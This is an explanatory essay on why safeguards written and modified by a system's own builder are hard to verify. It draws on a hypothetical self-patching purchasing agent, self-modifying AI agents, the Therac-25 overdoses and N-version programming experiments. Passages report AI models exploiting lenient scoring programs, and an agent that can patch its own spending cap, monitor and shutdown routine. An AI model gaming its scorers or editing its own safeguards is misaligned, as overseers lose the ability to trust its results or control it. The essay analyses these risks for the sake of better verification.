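# Why safeguards written and modified by a system's own builder are hard to verify

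## What does it mean for a builder to write its own safeguards?

A safeguard is a rule, mechanism or check meant to keep a system from causing harm. A system's safeguards are usually written by its builder, which may be a person, a company or, more recently, an AI system. This is normal and mostly sensible, but it gives everyone else weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because the builder may have made mistakes and also decides what counts as a mistake, looks for them, and reports whether it found any.

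Suppose a builder makes a software agent to do the purchasing for an office. A software agent is a program in which an AI model chooses its own steps and carries them out with tools such as a browser, a command line and a payment card. This agent has three safeguards. A spending cap stops it from paying out more than $100 a day. A monitor checks each action against a list of forbidden ones, such as sending customer records outside the company, and flags any match. A shutdown routine halts everything when the owner presses a button. The builder wrote and tested all three, and they passed. The agent is also allowed to patch its own code to work better, and the safeguards' code is in the same folder as the rest.

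Systems roughly like this exist. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own program. The agent has a spending limit that it cannot raise with its ordinary tools, a panel of AI models that reviews proposed changes, and a stop command that a supervising program handles before the agent does. One copy, named Hope, had run for 161 days by August 2026. Its builders count 1,085 self-modification commits (saved changes to its own code) and report that the agent wrote 94.2% of commits.

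Suppose a stranger has to decide whether to give the purchasing agent a company card. All three safeguards passed their tests, but that gives her little information. She would want to know whether the cap counts only card charges or also invoiced orders and subscriptions that bill next month. She would also want to see the monitor's list and find out what the shutdown routine leaves behind if the owner presses the button halfway through a payment. Finally, she would ask who tried to break the safeguards and whether the code has changed since then.

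### The terms, on the example

The shutdown routine is a failsafe, a safeguard that puts the system into a harmless state when something goes wrong. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines the word as "capable of preserving safety in the case of failure" and adds that each application needs its own definition of the safe conditions. Defining those conditions is most of the difficulty. Stopping is probably harmless for a purchasing agent, unless it stops after paying a supplier but before recording the payment, in which case it may pay again when restarted. Cutting the power to a drone in the air would make it crash. NIST's *fail safe*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, likewise defines a way of ending a system's functions that prevents damage to "specified" resources. In the example, the builder specified those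 resources.

Redundancy means that several components do the same safety job, so that one can fail without harm. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the US aviation regulator, lists backup systems as one technique of fail-safe design and states that a single technique is seldom adequate. The purchasing agent has three safeguards but hardly any redundancy, because each does a different job. If the cap fails, no other safeguard checks how much the agent spends. A second limit at the bank would help, unless a single cause disabled both limits at once (a common-mode failure).

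A specification is the written statement of what a system or safeguard must do. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a National Research Council committee study for the US National Academies, distinguishes it from a requirement, which concerns the world. For example, a requirement might be that the office must not spend more than $100 a day. The specification describes how the software must behave at its interface with the world, such as refusing any payment that would take the logged total above $100. Following this specification ensures that the requirement is met only on the assumption that all spending passes through the payment function.

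Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification captures what people need. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), an international board's basic syllabus for certifying software testers, warns against relying on verification in place of validation. An agent that orders on invoice can spend $5,000 while the cap passes every verification test, because the cap does exactly what its specification requires. The National Research Council committee held that only a tiny proportion of software failures come from code that departs from its specification, and that the largest class comes from errors in working out and recording the requirements. It also complained that good data on software failures hardly exist, so "tiny" is based more on practitioners' experience than on a count.

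People and programs can check a system thoroughly and still miss an error in a safeguard the system wrote for itself. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a research agent that he built and ran alone. In one mode, an AI model picks an open problem and writes the program that will score the answers. In one run, the model chose sorting networks for 31 inputs, where the goal is to use as few comparisons as possible and the record is 180. It wrote the scoring range backwards, so worse networks scored higher. A network with 186 comparisons scored a perfect 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364.

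Several checks missed this error before the final report. The system ran the scoring program on cases with known answers. A second agent tested it with 23 files of invalid solutions, and the program rejected all of them. That agent also calculated the record's score as 0.545, by reading the range as its author had intended. A third agent checked the final answer without seeing the scoring program. These checks showed that the program distinguished valid networks from invalid ones and counted comparisons correctly, but nobody had asked for a check that better networks scored higher. The error did no damage because no run found a valid network of 179. Ganesan had made the same mistake himself on an earlier chip-design task, and had cancelled that launch before any search began.

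Self-certification is the builder's own declaration that its system meets a safety requirement. The National Research Council puts it at one end of a range, with certification by a licensed third party at the other, and holds that no single regime suits every circumstance. Self-modification is when a system changes its own code, instructions, checks or weights (the numbers inside an AI model that training sets). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises against letting production systems change their own weights at all, because an agent could in principle alter its own objectives that way. It accepts that an agent may write new skills for itself if a human reviews each one before it joins the permanent library. Neither recommendation quite fits the purchasing agent, which patches code and can change the cap, the monitor and the shutdown routine.

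### Four roles in one safeguard

Saying that the builder "wrote" the spending cap lumps together four separate jobs: writing the rule (at most $100 a day), turning it into code, testing the code, and approving later changes to the rule, the code or the tests.

Security staff have long split jobs of this kind, mainly out of fear of dishonesty. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces a control from NIST's security catalogue that divides functions among different people, so that an insider who wants to abuse his access needs an accomplice. The control also bars the people who administer access from administering audits. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties*, which draws on the same catalogue, lists development, testing and administration as work for different individuals. A related control, in the Center's *NIST 800-53 CM-5*, lets only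 qualified and authorised people initiate changes. Dividing the work also catches honest mistakes, by a different mechanism.

If one person writes the cap's rule and also codes it, while others test and approve it, little is lost. A programmer who had received the rule from someone else might have asked how the ambiguous word "spend" applies to invoices, while one who wrote it knows what he meant and doesn't ask. A tester reading the rule for the first time may still raise the question. If the same person instead codes and tests, that fresh reading is lost, and the tests tend to cover the cases he already had in mind when he wrote the code. If the tester is also the approver, nobody else judges whether the testing was enough.

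Suppose next that the builder writes, codes and tests the rule for a spending cap, and someone else only approves it. If the builder thinks of spending as card charges, the rule will limit card charges, the code will count them, and the test will make them until the cap takes effect. The approver sees that the test passed but cannot tell from the result whether the cap is right or only consistent with the builder's idea of spending. The approver can still help by refusing a change, or by keeping a copy of the version that passed and comparing it with the one in use.

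When a test fails, a builder who holds all four roles can make it pass by repairing the code, relaxing the rule, or weakening the test. An outside approver would see which of these happened. Without one, the builder can choose any of them in good faith, and the record will list three safeguards and three passes whichever it was. In the example, the problem is slightly worse, because an agent that may patch its own safeguards has taken over part of the approver's role.

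Even when four different people fill the four roles, their degree of independence matters as well as their number. Colleagues who share an office and a manager may also share the assumption that spending means card charges.

### Three kinds of builder

A lone developer often holds all four roles. For the fourteen problems Ganesan ran before the autonomous mode existed, he chose each problem, wrote the program that judged the answers, launched the searches, fixed the faults and re-checked the results, with help from an AI coding assistant. By his own account, two of the judging programs were exploitable for a full round of search before he fixed them. A developer in this position knows the whole system and has no commercial pressure, only the wish to see it work, but nobody else is there to notice what the developer misses.

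A company can give the roles to different people, and many do. There may be no employee who understands the whole system, and the incentive is plainer because the company has something to sell. According to the National Research Council, if buyers cannot observe quality before they buy, a seller gains little by supplying more of it than its competitors, and overall quality can decline. Concern for reputation keeps up some minimum. Safeguards are an extreme case, because a working spending cap and a broken one look the same in ordinary use.

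When an AI system writes code for itself or its successor, whatever its training rewarded and whatever its current task scores act as its incentives, in place of a sales target. By that measure, a safeguard that blocks a high-scoring step is a drawback. The AI models that searched for solutions in Ganesan's system exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round. In two of the four cases, they described the exploit in their own reports or notebooks before Ganesan found it in the scores.

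Such a builder can read its own code much faster than a person can, but it may still miss what is wrong there, as may a reviewer of a similar kind. Razzhigaev and colleagues concede that the AI models on their review panel can share blind spots with the agent. The clearest difference from human builders is speed. Hope's 1,085 changes in 161 days average nearly seven a day. *Hyperagents* (2026), which concerns agents that also modify their own improvement procedure, warns that such systems could evolve far faster than humans can audit them.

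Despite these differences, all three kinds of builder are hard to verify for the same reasons. Each builder relies on one understanding of the system to create both the system and its safeguards, and the builder who decides whether the safeguards pass also benefits if they do.

### The case for letting builders do it

Builders know their system best, so it can still make sense for them to write its safeguards, and a rule against it would probably do harm. ISTQB recommends some independence in testing, but it also holds that independence does not replace familiarity and that developers efficiently find many defects in their own code. Some of the evidence can also come only from the builder. The National Research Council committee judged that a full argument for a system's dependability would cost too much to assemble after the fact, and is practical only when the developers build the system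 with that argument in mind.

Outside reviewers are also slow and expensive. ISTQB lists several drawbacks of using them: isolation from the development team, poor communication, sometimes hostility, delayed releases, and developers who feel less responsible for quality because somebody else will check. On a small project, the expense and delay can be out of proportion to the work. In the sorting-network run, the adversarial audit cost Ganesan 89 cents and the whole run took two hours and 38 minutes. It would be hard to hire a human reviewer for that little money and time.

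Most self-written checks seem to work, too, although nobody has the data to say what proportion do. In the first of Ganesan's three autonomous runs, the built-in audit rejected a task because the record it proposed to beat was out of date, which prevented a false claim of discovery. Hope's review panel has recently blocked 63.5% of the changes submitted to it. The panel therefore has a real effect, but we can't tell from this rate whether it approved the right changes.

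Even if she accepts all of this, the stranger with the company card needs evidence that does not depend on her opinion of the builder before she can decide whether to hand the card over. The National Research Council committee put the burden of proof on the developer. It asked for an explicit claim, the claim's assumptions about the environment, evidence that others can assess independently, and somebody to be accountable if the claim fails. For the spending cap, the claim might be that no more than $100 a day leaves the office's accounts by any route, assuming the agent holds one card and has no authority to order on credit. The evidence would include the routes the builder considered, the tests and who ran them, a way to confirm that the tested version is the one in use, and the names of those who may change it.

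The published record on Hope meets part of this standard. Razzhigaev and colleagues state explicitly that there is no recorded episode of resistance to operator shutdown, and this may well be true. Their code is public, but the deployment's review figures come from a redacted export of its operating records, so outsiders can read the figures but have no obvious way to recount them.

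## Why do builders miss the faults in their own failsafes?

Builders tend to test a failsafe with the same understanding of the system that they had when they wrote it. One of the best-documented examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), wrote the safety software, tested it and judged it safe, and stood by that judgement for months after the first injuries.

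In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) based their account on lawsuits and regulators' files. They had no access to AECL's development records and inferred much about the programming from letters and testimony. In *Medical Devices*, a later retelling, Leveson adds that nobody officially investigated the accidents. The overdoses are well established, but the account of how AECL worked is therefore incomplete.

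### What the software replaced

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons, which magnets swept across the skin to spread the dose. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam with about 100 times the current at a target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evened out and weakened. A turntable moved the right equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. A third position held only a mirror, used to line up the patient with a light, and the beam was never supposed to come on there. If the high-current beam came on without the target and filter in place, the patient got an enormous dose.

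The previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks (devices that block an action until some condition holds) and separate circuits that kept the beam off if the magnets were not spreading it. It could run without its computer, which only added convenience. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and chose to leave out some of that hardware. Software now positioned the turntable, checked its position and controlled whether the beam could come on.

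According to Leveson and Turner, a single programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years in assembly language, which specifies the processor's individual instructions. The software was based on code from an older machine, the Therac-6, begun in 1972. AECL also reused routines from the Therac-20, which its quality assurance manager apparently did not know until after the Therac-25 accidents. The programmer left in 1986, and Leveson and Turner could find no information about the programmer's training. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later found little evidence of a written software specification or test plan.

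AECL did a small amount of its software testing on a simulator and most of it on the complete machine. The quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. That much use is decent evidence about how a machine behaves in ordinary operation, but both of the faults that Leveson and Turner could trace occurred only with unusual timing.

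### The editing fault at Tyler

On 21 March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and pressed return through the remaining lines, and the screen showed that the beam was ready. When she turned it on, the machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". It showed that only 6 of the 202 units she had requested had been delivered. Pauses were common and had always been harmless, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations indicated that the dose may have been 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second. The patient died five months later. On 11 April the operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

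Several routines in the program ran at the same time and passed information through shared variables. The fault arose as follows.

1. When the cursor reached the bottom line, the keyboard routine set a flag meaning that data entry was complete. The flag stayed on even if the operator moved the cursor back up.
2. The keyboard routine stored the chosen mode in a two-byte variable. One routine read the first of these bytes to position the turntable, while the data-entry routine read the other to choose the beam settings.
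3. The data-entry routine then set a series of magnets, which took about eight seconds. A delay routine ran once for each magnet and should have watched for edits throughout. It did so only while a second flag was on, and it switched that flag off at the end of its first run. It therefore missed any edit made while the later magnets were being set.
4. If the operator changed X-rays to electrons in those seconds and returned to the bottom line, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The data-entry routine found the completion flag on and let the treatment go ahead. Apparently no part of the program compared the turntable with the beam settings.

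AECL's tests would have revealed this fault only if somebody had corrected the mode quickly enough. Operators get that fast by filling in the same form hundreds of times, but a tester had no particular reason to type that quickly. After the first Tyler accident, two AECL engineers ran the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, and practised until he could produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer who tried the next day also failed until Hager explained how fast to type.

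The Therac-20 had the same fault. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, had noticed that his machine's fuses blew whenever new students practised on it, sometimes three times a week. After hearing about Tyler, he traced the blown fuses to the odd ways the students edited their entries. The Therac-20's separate circuits had kept the beam off each time, so the fault was only a nuisance. Years without injury had shown only that the circuits worked, and AECL had moved the code to a machine that lacked them.

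### The counter at Yakima

On 17 January 1987, an operator in Yakima, Washington, finished lining up a patient while the turntable was in the mirror position. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable into place for treatment, but the beam came on with the mirror still in its path. The patient was prescribed 86 rads, but AECL's measurements suggest that he received 8,000 to 10,000 over two attempts. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April of complications related to the overdose.

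The program ran a test routine several hundred times while it waited for the set-up to finish, and each pass added one to a variable called Class3. Another routine checked the turntable only if Class3 was not zero, and blocked the beam if the turntable was out of place. Class3 occupied one byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 gave zero. On every 256th pass the program skipped the check, and if the operator pressed "set" at that moment, nothing stopped the beam.

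AECL repaired the fault by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on every pass. The programmer had only needed the value to be nonzero, and the original code added one each time, which gives a nonzero value 255 times out of 256.

A test could easily miss this fault. Suppose, as a rough model, that a tester presses "set" with the turntable out of place, and the presses fall at random among the passes. The chance of missing the rollover in *n* attempts is (255/256)^*n*. Fifty attempts give only about an 18% chance of seeing the fault, and the tester would need roughly 770 for a 95% chance. The fault must have been much rarer in practice, since clinics used these machines for years with few known overdoses. Ed Miller, an FDA official, later concluded that testing is unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting within a very short time.

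### How the maker judged itself

AECL's first formal safety analysis, in March 1983, was a fault tree, a diagram that traces a feared event back to the failures that could cause it, with a probability for each. The analysts left out programming errors, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them. They also assumed that software does not wear out, which is true, but software can still have design errors. They put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ (one in 100 billion) and of it selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹. According to Leveson and Turner, the report justified neither number.

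AECL's first responses to the six accidents were as follows.

| Accident | AECL's first response |
|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | Told the clinic's physicist that the suspected cause was impossible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | Suspected a faulty switch on the turntable |
| Yakima, December 1985 | Wrote that no malfunction of the machine could have caused the injury |
| Tyler, March 1986 | Said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
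| Tyler, April 1986 | Reproduced the fault once the hospital's physicist had explained how |
| Yakima, January 1987 | Checked the hardware for a week, then found a second software fault |

At Hamilton the machine paused five times, each time displaying that it had delivered no dose, and the patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the failure. They suspected one of the switches that reported the turntable's position, and while investigating they found that a single wrong bit could make the position signal ambiguous. They redesigned that part, added a software check, and told hospitals that their analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. In its final report to the FDA, AECL conceded that it could not be firm about the cause.

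Leveson and Turner guess that the figure came from combining the switch's failure rate with those of the other interlocks. If so, it described how much less likely one kind of hardware failure had become, and it would not measure the risk if software had caused the Hamilton overdose. After the second Yakima accident, the FDA's Miller thought the software fault found there had probably caused the Hamilton overdose too.

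AECL's claim of improved safety also made the next accident harder to recognise. When a Yakima patient developed a striped burn in December 1985, the staff considered many explanations and even X-rayed her heating pad to see if its wires matched the stripes. According to Leveson and Turner, the hospital's physicist later wrote that they had not believed it was an overdose because AECL had fitted new safety devices and claimed such a large improvement.

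AECL made a similar claim in September 1986, when it told the FDA that its planned corrections for Tyler would improve safety by many orders of magnitude. Four months later, an unrelated fault caused the second Yakima accident. AECL's quality assurance manager said the corrections, which had not yet been installed, would have prevented it. He may have been right, because they included a hardware circuit that would stop a dangerous beam whatever the cause.

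### What outsiders added

Outsiders had asked for independent hardware much earlier. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a potentiometer, an electrical position sensor, to check the turntable's position independently of the computer. In November, Canada's radiation protection bureau asked for such a device and for the machine to stop completely after a dose malfunction, so that an operator could not continue by pressing a key. The clinic's lawyer repeated the request for a sensor in January 1986. AECL did not install one at that time. It still let operators continue by pressing a key, but reduced the permitted retries from five to three.

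After Tyler, the FDA declared the machine defective and demanded a plan of corrections. AECL's first version, in June 1986, already included a circuit, independent of the software, that would shut off the beam after one abnormally strong pulse. The FDA then sent the plan back several times with questions about specifications, test plans and side effects of the changes. Late in the review, a reviewer noticed that AECL's test data for the Tyler repair showed the opposite of what AECL claimed. In the data, editing the prescription appeared to have no effect. AECL replied that a technician had filled in the form wrongly and that the repair worked. That is plausible, but AECL had submitted the results as proof without noticing the contradiction.

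The clinics also pressed AECL, and some had fitted extra protection of their own, including an interlock in Vancouver that AECL called redundant. In March 1987 users, regulators and AECL met and agreed on a list of changes. When asked about independent evaluation of the software, AECL's representative said that two outside experts had reviewed it, but he could not name them. AECL also refused to show users the source code.

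In February 1987 both governments had AECL advise clinics to stop routine treatment, and the suspension lasted until August. The FDA had concluded that software alone could not keep the machine safe, and it required a hardware interlock on the turntable. The final plan of July 1987 included that interlock, the position sensor and the single-pulse shutdown. Such a circuit can work even if nobody knows what has gone wrong in the program. In a paper that year, quoted by Leveson and Turner, Miller wrote that he could not be certain the FDA and AECL had found every software problem, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results. This claim was more modest than AECL's claim to have improved safety by orders of magnitude, and much easier to support.

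But outside review had failed earlier. The FDA had let the Therac-25 onto the market as substantially equivalent to existing products. It also audited AECL's changes after the Hamilton accident, and clinics resumed normal operation, but auditing a repair is of limited use if the maker has misidentified the fault.

### How a misunderstanding passes its own tests

In the spending-cap example, one mistaken belief about what counts as spending shaped the rule, the code and the test, so the test passed and probably made the builder more confident. The Tyler fault may have come from the belief that an operator who reaches the bottom line has finished, which the completion flag encoded. A tester who shares that belief will fill in the form from top to bottom and start the beam, which works. To expose the fault, the tester has to go back up the form at the wrong moment. This account is a reconstruction,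 because AECL documented little of its testing. The programmer did foresee some editing, since the delay routine checked for edits. Such a fault is harder to notice because the belief behind it was wrong about timing but right about much else.

The Yakima counter is an exception to this pattern. The intention was sound, but the programmer made a slip in carrying it out, and the testers missed it because it caused a failure only under rare timing. Leveson and Turner regard the Therac-25 as unusual in this respect because they hold, as the National Research Council committee did, that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements. Tests derived from a correct requirement can catch a coding slip if they run in the right conditions, but repeating a test won't reveal a mistake in the requirement it was derived from.

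AECL also had a broader misconception, that dangerous computer failures come from hardware. Its designers removed hardware protection and did not back up the software that replaced it. The 1983 analysts counted broken components and left out programming errors. After Hamilton, the engineers looked for a faulty switch, and they then calculated the benefit of their repair as if the switch had been the cause. Different people probably did these jobs, so several employees can share an assumption as easily as one person can hold it throughout. (Even programmers who work separately can make the same mistakes, which limits what backups can do.)

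### Experiments on testers

People who test software mostly try to show that it works. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people of varying expertise tested programs. They tended to test only what the specification described, and greater expertise and fuller specifications only partly reduced this tendency. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 2005), a review of this research, reports about four tests meant to show that a program works for every one that challenges it. Skilled computer scientists who had no specification made one up and then showed the same bias.

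Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of earlier studies, links it to more defects in software already in use. *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) raises the same concern about people who build their own spreadsheets. They often have no training in testing and must judge their own work. The paper bases this concern on general psychology, not on a count of errors.

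*How do students test software units?* (2021) describes a university data structures course in which students wrote tests along with their programs. The instructor, Edwards, graded the tests by branch coverage, the share of a program's either-or decisions that the tests exercise in both directions. Average coverage was 95.4%, but when Edwards ran the tests against all the students' programs, they detected 13.6% of the bugs. Nearly all the students had tested only the normal case, and 90% of their tests were the same. A test can execute a line of code without trying the value that makes it fail. *Automated Assessment of Student-written Tests Based on Defect-detection Capability*, a dissertation on the same problem, also finds that coverage sometimes overestimates how good tests are.

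None of these results directly shows that authors are worse than colleagues at checking the same code. Showing that would take an experiment that compares how many faults authors and their peers find in the same programs. Edwards measured the quality of students' tests against everybody's programs, so his figure does not measure how blind students were to their own mistakes. His students also earned grades for coverage. In the experiments by Teasley and colleagues, the bias does not seem to depend on having written the program.

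Adding a second person may not solve the problem, because a tester who works from the builder's specification, and tests mainly what it describes, will tend to miss whatever the builder left out. Hager and the Tyler operator did better because she remembered what she had typed and how fast, information that AECL's engineers lacked.

### What only the author could find

AECL itself found the Yakima counter fault. The users had no source code and could see only that the beam had come on when it should not have. Leveson and Turner's explanation of the Tyler fault likewise comes from a description that AECL wrote for the FDA. People who know a program can trace an odd symptom to a line of code much faster than outsiders can, which fits ISTQB's view that developers find many defects in their own work.

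AECL also did better when the FDA required a broader safety analysis. The FDA's approval in May 1987 was conditional on an independent analysis, which, unlike the one from 1983, covered the software. It identified four potentially hazardous parts of the system that the existing plan did not address. AECL hired an outside consultant to inspect the relevant code. The consultant found no path through the code that would make the functions controlling the beam's spread and energy misbehave, but could not reach high confidence because the code was complex and time was short. AECL then sensibly added hardware interlocks for both functions, giving protection that did not depend on the author's knowledge or the consultant's inspection, neither of which had been enough.

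### Leveson's view thirty years later

In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) revisited the causes of the accidents to see what had improved. Audit trails, the running records that would have helped diagnose the overdoses, were limited by 1980s technology but are now common. But systems now collect so much data that engineers often spot a problem in it only after a serious accident. She still thought the FDA's original response was impressive, but considered its later follow-through weak.

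On most other points she saw little progress. Engineers were still replacing hardware backups with software and assuming that code with a long record in one machine would be safe in another. Nearly all standards for safety-critical software concentrated on whether the code meets its requirements, although in her view almost all software-related accidents come from flaws in the requirements. She also wrote that in every software-related accident she had studied over 30 years, somebody had used a calculated probability to convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. Her cases show that such numbers can give false comfort, but not how often they do, because correct risk assessments rarely lead to accident reports.

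As an alternative, she pointed to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bases safety decisions only on verifiable observations, measurements or tests and does not accept predicted probabilities. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average, and in the following 54 years it lost none that was in the programme. We can't tell from a before-and-after comparison how much of this came from the rule about evidence. Under that rule, AECL could have reported its inconclusive switch tests, but not its claim that safety had improved by five orders of magnitude.

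## Does redundancy help when one designer writes every layer?

Leveson and Turner guessed that AECL arrived at its five orders of magnitude by combining the failure rate of one switch with those of the other interlocks. The usual argument for redundancy uses the same arithmetic. If two layers of protection each fail on one occasion in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both fail together on about one occasion in a million. In general, if independent layers each fail with probability *p*, two fail together with probability *p*² and three with probability *p*³.

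The multiplication holds only if the failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. This is often nearly true of parts that wear out, but programs don't wear out, and a copy has the same faults as the original. A copy still gives some protection, because two copies rarely run in exactly the same state. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records of Tandem computers in which a second copy, running slightly out of step, coped with 82% of the failures that software caused. But a design mistake that makes one copy fail will also make the other fail if it receives the same input in the same state.

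Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1978 in an attempt to make design mistakes independent too. N people or teams separately write programs from the same specification. All the programs run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. Avizienis's "fundamental conjecture" was that people who work separately will seldom make errors that coincide.

### Why separate authors still fail together

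Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written separately do not necessarily fail independently. They imagined a large population of programmers who all write a program for the same specification, and defined θ(*x*) as the proportion of these programs that give a wrong answer on input *x*.

Now pick two programs at random. On a given input *x*, both fail with probability θ(*x*)², because the picks are independent. Averaging over all the inputs that the system will meet gives

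P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure probability of a single program, so the first term is *p*². The second term, the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero if practically every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and two separately written programs fail together, on average, more often than multiplication predicts.

The extra term can be much larger than the first. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each hard input causes 10% of programs to fail, and that no program ever fails on the rest. A single program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Multiplying the two programs' failure probabilities gives one joint failure per million inputs, but the true rate is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or 100 per million. If the first program fails, the input must be hard, so the second program fails with probability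 0.1 rather than 0.001.

Voting still helps in this example. The probability that at least two of the three programs fail on a hard input is 0.028, so the vote fails on 280 of every million inputs overall. One program alone would fail on 1,000, and if the programs failed independently, the vote would fail on about three.

Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, the proportion of programs that fail on a given input, so they tried invented distributions. In one, no program failed on about 99% of inputs, and between 1% and 10% of programs failed on each of the others. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but seventeen by their formula. They also found that adding versions can make failure more likely. If 60% of programmers get some input wrong, a single program fails on it 60% of the time, a majority vote of three fails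 about 65% of the time, and larger votes fail even more often.

These results are averages over many possible choices of programs. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs and so do better together than independence predicts. But a buyer usually can't know in advance that she has such a pair.

### Deliberately different methods

Programmers who are free to work as they like tend to find the same things hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to teams that must use different methods, such as different languages or testing techniques. Each method then has its own difficulty, θ_A(*x*) or θ_B(*x*), and the chance of a joint failure becomes

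P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the numerical example, if method A can fail only on one 1% of inputs and method B only on a separate 1%, they never fail together.

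At low failure rates, doing better than independence adds little. In the example, eliminating the positive covariance would prevent about 99 failures of the pair per million, leaving the one that independence predicts. Negative covariance could prevent at most that one. Methods with unrelated weaknesses would therefore bring nearly all of the benefit, so nobody has to find methods whose weaknesses are exact opposites.

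The Therac-20's separate circuits gave this kind of protection because an odd sequence of edits could confuse the program without affecting them. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, says doing better than independence is theoretically possible. That is a fair summary of forced diversity, because the formula shows what to aim for, but an engineer who chooses two languages or two testing methods still has to guess the covariance.

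### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read up to 100 points from a simulated radar, checked fifteen mostly geometric conditions, and decided whether to allow a launch. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work with each other and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests.

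Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output values was wrong. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99% of the inputs.

Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate how often two or more would fail on the same input if they failed independently. In the experiment, two or more failed on 1,255 inputs. That is 100.51 standard deviations above the expected number, which implies that about 126 were expected. The programs failed together roughly ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

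Programs written by students at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. The specification had already been used in an earlier experiment that exposed its ambiguities, and Knight and Leveson believed that it caused none of the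 shared faults.

They suggested two explanations. The first is that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and the students did name much the same parts as difficult when asked. The second is that compilers and tests may catch mistakes that only one person makes more easily than common misconceptions. If so, the faults that survive testing would tend to be the shared ones, and a builder who tests each layer thoroughly would end up with layers that seldom fail but tend to fail together when they do.

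### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and several of his former students rejected the result. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections at length and answers each one. This report's account of the objections comes mainly from those quotations, which Knight and Leveson selected.

The critics argued that N-version programming is a rigorous process and that Knight and Leveson had studied only a casual version of it, with student programmers, limited testing and a six-page specification that left little room for diversity. In a UCLA study that followed the proper process, the critics had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

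Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA study had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures coincide. Two different mistakes, in unrelated parts of two programs, can produce wrong answers on the same input. They also pointed out that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages because it prescribed algorithms and variables, which left the programmers less freedom to differ. As for quality, their students' programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. A group led by NASA's Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, had since tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

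The reply is convincing on the narrow question of whether separately written programs fail independently. The UCLA figures fit the idea that testing removes the unshared mistakes first, because tests after acceptance found only five more faults and two of those were identical. Five faults are too few to prove anything, though. The critics had a stronger argument when they said that a student exercise of a few hundred lines cannot settle how well the method works in industry. Knight and Leveson had already said so themselves, and they had confined their conclusion to one problem and recommended caution with systems where lives are at stake.

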